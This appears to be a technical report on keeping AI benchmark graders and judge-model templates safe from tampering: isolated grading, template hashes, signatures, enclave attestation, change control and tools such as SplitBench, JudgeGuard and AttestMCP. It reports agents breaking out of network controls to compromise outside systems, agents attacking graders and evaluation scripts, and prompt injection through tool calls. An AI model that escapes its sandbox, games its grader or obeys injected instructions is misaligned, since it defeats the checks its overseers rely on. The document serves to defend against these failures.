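The critics are right that evaluators should restrict access, but this may not be enough with stronger agents, because the restrictions also have to withstand attack. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got around network controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, while looking for material related to their tasks. Houlamy and colleagues report that the agents exploited flaws in a package mirror, a server they were allowed to download software from.

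### Keeping the grader out of reach

Grading in a separate container helps unless the agent's code still runs beside the tests or answers. In an experiment by Zeng and others, attackers who could read the grading code succeeded in 63% of attempts even though grading took place in a clean, separate container.

Houlamy and colleagues designed SplitBench to separate running the tests from judging the results. The agent works in one environment. When it stops, SplitBench copies its changed files into a new environment, which has no network access, and runs them there on the test inputs. A trusted program elsewhere holds the expected answers, compares them with the outputs and gives the verdict. Even if the agent's code takes over the test environment, it cannot pass by reporting success unless the outputs are also correct. Some regression tests, which check that existing features still work,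 are an exception. Each test, or group of tests that belong together, gets a fresh environment, so one cannot interfere with the next.

AI agents converted 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench and another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, to SplitBench's design at a median cost of about $10 per task. SplitBench's grades matched those of the original graders on 98.7% of attempts. Most of the other 22 tasks didn't fit the design because they needed something like a running service or had a speed target.

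The original graders accepted 230 of 429 prepared attacks, and SplitBench accepted none. That zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers admitted a converted task only if it rejected its attacks. In a harder test, the attacking agents could see exactly how each task was graded, except for the answer key. SplitBench rejected three-quarters of their attempts. Most of the rest exploited weak tests inherited from the original benchmarks, and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself.

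The same separation would suit a benchmark with a judge model. The evaluator would keep the template, rubric, answer key and parser outside every environment that runs the agent's code, and pass only the finished work to the judge. The agent would then have no more access than any other content author. It could still put manipulative text in its work, and Houlamy and colleagues haven't tested that case, because SplitBench grades with ordinary code.

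## Proving which template was run: change control, signatures and attestation

Keeping the template outside the agent's environment protects it from the agent, but anyone who reads the score still has to trust the evaluator's account of which template ran. The evaluator can support that account with evidence collected during the run. The easiest kind to produce is a hash, a short string that a program calculates from a file and that changes if even one character does. Attestation is more demanding because it requires a special chip to sign a record of the code a computer ran and the data it used.

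### A hash stored with every score

A verdict depends on more than the template, so the hash should cover everything about the judging that the evaluator controls:

$$h = H(\text{template} \,\|\, \text{rubric} \,\|\, \text{judge version} \,\|\, \text{settings} \,\|\, \text{parser})$$

*H* is a standard hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins the parts, each preceded by its length. Without the lengths, someone could move a sentence from the end of the template to the start of the rubric without changing the hash. The settings include the judge's randomness and reasoning effort.

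In the imaginary benchmark, the evaluator approves one package of these five parts and keeps its hash where the pipeline cannot overwrite it. The pipeline recalculates the hash when it loads the package and stores the result with each of the 10,000 scores.

| Change | Effect on the hash | Does the evaluator find out? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the rubric without approval | No longer matches the approved hash | Yes |
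| Someone swaps the judge for a weaker model | No longer matches, if the recorded version is the one that answered | Usually |
| A test-taker puts an instruction in a submission | None | No |
| Reviewers approve a harmful rubric edit | Matches the newly approved hash | Only that the rubric changed, and when |

The hash exposes an unapproved edit however small it is, including a hidden condition that a spot check would probably miss.

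A swapped judge is harder to detect when a provider hosts the model, because the hash covers only the model's name. NAAIMES warns that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and that a provider's changes can be hard to detect from average results. An evaluator who runs a downloaded judge can hash the weights file instead of the name.

A hash doesn't protect against the problems in the other two rows. Submissions are supposed to differ, so the package excludes them, and an attack in one leaves it unchanged. If reviewers approve a rubric edit that passes validation but still causes drift, its hash goes on the approved list like any other. The evaluator can still use the hashes to tell which rubric produced each score and avoid comparing scores from different rubrics.

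The choice of text to hash also matters. According to xAI's July 2025 account, other code brought old instructions back into Grok's prompt, which a hash of the published prompt file would have missed. To detect such changes, an evaluator can log each complete request just before it leaves the machine. Ordinary code can then fill the approved template with the stored question and submission and compare the result with the log, even for 10,000 requests. This check would still miss text that the model's provider adds after the request arrives.

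An intruder who can edit both the template and its stored hash can make them match again. A digital signature makes this harder. The reviewer signs the approved hash with a private key, and the pipeline holds only the public key, which can check signatures but not create them. An intruder who controls the whole machine could still remove the check. A dishonest evaluator could also sign one template and run another, and an outsider who saw only the signature could not tell.

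### How an attestable audit works

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses audits in which the auditor and the model developer do not trust each other. The developer will not hand over the model's weights, the auditor will not reveal the test, and both have to use a computer that belongs to somebody else. The paper proposes running the audit in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which the researchers compare to a small, shielded, encrypted computer inside a computer. The machine's owner can switch the enclave off but should not be able to read or alter what happens inside it.

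The audit has five steps.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the audit code and the dataset.
2. The enclave starts from a public software image. The chip records measurements (hashes) of its firmware and that image. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys, and the chip signs the measurements together with the public key, using a secret key that nobody can extract.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature against the hardware vendor's public key and compare the measurements with an image they trust. The developer then encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the code and dataset, so that only this enclave can read them.
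4. The enclave decrypts everything and runs the audit code against the model in a sandbox, a restricted area from which hostile code should not be able to interfere with the rest of the enclave. The audit code produces one overall score.
5. The enclave hashes the model and the audit material, and the chip signs an attestation that links these hashes to the score. The enclave publishes the score and the attestation in a transparency log, a public record that anyone can consult, and shuts down.

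In outline, the final signature is

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_k\big(\text{PCR},\; H(M),\; H(\text{code}+\text{data}),\; H(R)\big)$$

where *k* is the chip's secret key, PCR stands for the measurements of the firmware and software image, *M* is the model and *R* is the score.

This formula follows the written description, but the pseudocode differs. Its signing step receives the hashes of the model and the audit material but not the score, which the enclave publishes separately. A literal implementation would produce a signature that proves which test ran but could accompany any score, so it would not prove the result, as the system is meant to do. The omission is probably a slip, because the listings for the other two protocols include the output and a neighbouring line also uses the wrong variable.

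A verifier who has never seen the model or the questions can check that the signature came from genuine hardware. They can also rebuild the public image and compare its measurements with the signed ones, check that the audit hash is the one the regulator approved, and confirm that two models underwent the same audit. A further protocol extends this verification to users. An enclave loads a model only if its hash matches the audited one, and signs each reply together with the prompt and the audit score.

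An attestation proves that a run took place, but not that it was the only one. A developer could repeat an audit and hope that a bad result never reached the log. The enclave is supposed to publish every score, but whoever controls the network could block the message, and Schnabl and colleagues exclude such attacks from their threat model. They also leave out replay prevention, which a real system would need to stop anyone from presenting an old attestation as new.

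### Whether the measurements cover the template

Schnabl and colleagues print the prompt templates for their three benchmarks but do not state where the enclave stores them. If the templates are in the audit code, the dataset or the software image, changing a word in a template would change one of the signed hashes. If the code fetches a template from somewhere else during the run, such as a shared prompt library, the template could change without affecting any of the hashes.

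The pseudocode hashes the code and dataset together, so an outsider who has the published template but not the secret questions cannot recalculate the hash to confirm that the template was used. The regulator can, because it has both. Giving the template and rubric their own hash in the attestation would let the public check them while the questions stayed private.

Schnabl and colleagues list LLM-as-a-judge among the types of benchmark but did not run one. A judge would add a second model to the audit. If its weights were in the enclave, the chip could sign their hash too. Evaluators who rent a judge hosted elsewhere would face a serious gap, because the attestation could show what the audit code sent but not which model answered or what other instructions that model had.

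Attestation also does nothing about manipulative submissions. The null model could have earned a perfectly valid attestation for beating GPT-4 without answering a question.

### The prototype and its cost

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight so it would fit in memory. Schnabl and colleagues sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: XSum (summarising news), MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and ToxicChat (messages that may provoke toxic replies). They repeated the tests without an enclave, and with an uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU).

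| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors. By their prices, it cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. They put this second figure at 21.7, which is too low because it compares the GPU with ordinary processors that had no enclave.

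Very little of this overhead came from the security itself. With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10% slower. The cost doubled because the enclave needed a larger machine and had to leave part of it to the host system. Most of the remaining difference came from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs that support enclaves, such as Nvidia's H100, to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times, but they have not built one.

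If a judge of this size generated 100 tokens for each of 10,000 verdicts, the run would cost about $58 in the enclave, compared with $1.20 on the GPU. Most evaluators could easily afford that, but the time is a bigger concern, since one enclave would need more than six days and the GPU less than an hour and a half.

The enclave did not noticeably change the results. The differences among the three setups with compressed models are within sampling error for 500 questions. The GPU's lead is larger, and part of it may come from unreadable replies. Excluding replies that the parser could not read raises the enclave's score from 51.4% to 57.4%, which implies that about one reply in ten was unreadable. Either score could carry a valid signature, so a verifier would need the parser's rule to interpret it, which is a good reason to include the parser in the hash.

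A preliminary protocol compresses the model inside an enclave and signs an attestation that the small version came from the large one. A developer could then deploy the large model based on an audit of the small one, even though the attestation would not prove that the two behave alike.

### Trust in the hardware

The attestation depends on the chip's secret key and the enclave's isolation. In the prototype, Amazon both supplies the security hardware and runs the cloud service, so an auditor who distrusts Amazon gains little. The protocol should also work on Intel and AMD hardware, though Schnabl and colleagues left that for future work.

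Researchers have broken such hardware. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that read secrets from patterns in encrypted memory, send malicious interrupts to a protected machine, or give the processor false information about where its memory is. The signed measurements identify the software image, so a verifier can reject flawed versions, but only after someone has found the flaws.

An evaluator could run the same audit on several vendors' hardware and let each reader decide which signature to trust. A forged result would then be less likely to convince everyone, but secrets would be more likely to leak, since breaking any one enclave would expose both the weights and the questions. This approach looks much better when the template is public and the judge is a downloadable model, because there are few secrets to leak.

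Cryptographic proofs can avoid the need for trusted hardware. South and others use them to prove that a particular model produced a particular evaluation result. Schnabl and colleagues describe this approach as orders of magnitude slower than their own.

### Reviews, version histories and fixed tests

Organisations have to decide who may change a template, since neither a hash nor an attestation determines that. Most of the advice on this comes from software engineering.

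Restricted write access has the fewest advocates. *Reproducible by Default*, a web guide for product managers, recommends making each version of an evaluation set read-only, giving it a fixed hash and a change log, and requiring both a product manager and a subject expert to approve a new version. The expert's approval is useful because a subject expert is more likely than a programmer to notice that a rubric no longer rewards careful answers.

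MLflow, an open-source project for managing machine-learning work, similarly advises evaluators to treat a dataset of reference answers like production code, with versions, change logs and a review before anyone alters an answer. It warns that a dataset that changes without a record "silently invalidates every historical comparison". Both sources discuss test questions and answers, but the case for reviewing a template is at least as strong.

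Reviews work only if nobody can bypass them, as somebody did at xAI in May 2025. Code-hosting services can require a second person to approve changes to the main copy of a template. But if the pipeline also accepts copies from an engineer's own folder, it may run a template that nobody else approved.

NHIMG, an industry security site, recommends rerunning an application's tests whenever its prompts, models or retrieval logic change. An evaluator can do the same for a judge by keeping a fixed set of old submissions, with the scores the judge gave them when the evaluator last validated it. After any change, the judge scores them again.

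Suppose there are 50 such submissions and a score typically moves by 0.1 when the judge repeats its work. The average would then move by only about 0.014 by chance, so Guo and Cai's deduction of 0.3 would be obvious. The same test can reveal that a provider has altered a rented judge, which a hash of the model's name cannot. However, it is no better than a spot check at finding a hidden condition that affects only one question. Running the test on a schedule, as well as after known changes, would help catch unannounced ones. *Reproducible by Default* suggests a monthly run on the first version of the dataset.

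Nobody seems to have measured how many bad template changes any of these practices prevents. The closest evidence concerns restricted access. In Atinafu and Cohen's experiment, locking the evaluation script ended successful tampering by agents, but the experiment did not involve employees, who may have a legitimate reason to edit the file.

### NIST AI 800-2 and the records to keep

The US government's guidance on these evaluations is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It is voluntary and, as of early December, apparently still a draft. NIST released it on January 30, 2026, and took comments for 60 days. On November 24, NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments on a separate draft about another type of evaluation. It will accept comments until February 22.

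The 800-2 draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analyzing and reporting results. It aims for validity, transparency and reproducibility, and recording prompts and scoring methods serves all three. NIST does not mention protection against tampering, a separate aim, in its announcement, but it did ask commenters to identify important practices missing from the draft.

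The NAAIMES guide builds on the NIST draft and is more specific about records. It is the network's first guidance document of this kind, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Under the guide, evaluators should keep full logs of the inputs and outputs of both the model under test and the judge. They should also record the model version, the provider, the prompt templates, the scoring configuration and the code's commit hash, which identifies a saved version of the files in a repository. Each log should be labelled with the purpose of the run, so that nobody mistakes a debugging run for the final test.

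A commit hash alone does not prove which template was run. If an engineer edits a template on the evaluation machine and runs it without committing the change, the pipeline can still report the old hash. NAAIMES advises also recording the template text, which solves this problem as long as the pipeline copies the text it actually used.

NAAIMES also recommends three-part version numbers. The first number marks a significant design change, the second an addition or adjustment, and the third a bug fix. Merely rewording a criterion can change a judge's verdicts, even though an evaluator might reasonably number it as a bug fix, so a small version change is not a reason to skip the fixed tests.

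The guide calls for all of this so that others can trace and reproduce a result. It doesn't restrict who may edit the templates or require evaluators to store the logs where template editors can't change them. Logs that an intruder can rewrite are useful for finding honest mistakes but much less useful for detecting sabotage.

### JudgeGuard and AttestMCP

As Maloyan's thesis describes it, the JudgeGuard software suite is a tool for testing a judge against attacks. One module generates attacks, a second sends them to the judge, a third calculates how often they succeed, and a fourth stores the results. The third module also returns a score to the first, so an evolutionary search can improve the attacks. Despite its name, JudgeGuard does not protect the template from edits or screen live submissions. Maloyan reports that the satellite company Viasat uses it in production.

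JudgeGuard could help with change control, because an evaluator could rerun the same attacks whenever the template or judge changed. Faster inference software cut a full evaluation of 1,000 prompts, with roughly eight model calls per prompt, from 47 minutes to about 10 on one GPU. JudgeGuard also stores a run identifier, the time, the model configuration and the generation settings with each result. These records help, but Maloyan does not mention a hash or signature that would show whether someone had altered them.

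AttestMCP, described in a separate part of the thesis, is more relevant to unauthorised changes. It controls which tools an AI agent may call. Before the agent reads any untrusted data, the software fixes a table of permitted tools and arguments, which the agent cannot extend afterwards. Each call carries a code calculated with a secret session key, so a forged or altered call fails the check. This took less than 0.1 milliseconds per call, while the model itself typically needed 300 to 800 milliseconds. An evaluator could apply the same principle to a judge by fixing and signing the template before the first submission arrives, which would add negligible overhead.

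According to Maloyan, the code proves where a call came from and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the user wanted it, because an agent that has obeyed an injected instruction sends its call through the same legitimate channel. The table of permissions limits the damage such a call can do. Signed templates have the same problem, since someone who stole an engineer's account could make an edit that carries a valid signature. In tests on 847 scenarios, AttestMCP and the thesis's other defences for agents together reduced the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 12.4%. Those attacks targeted agents' tool calls, and Maloyan did not test the method on a judge's template.
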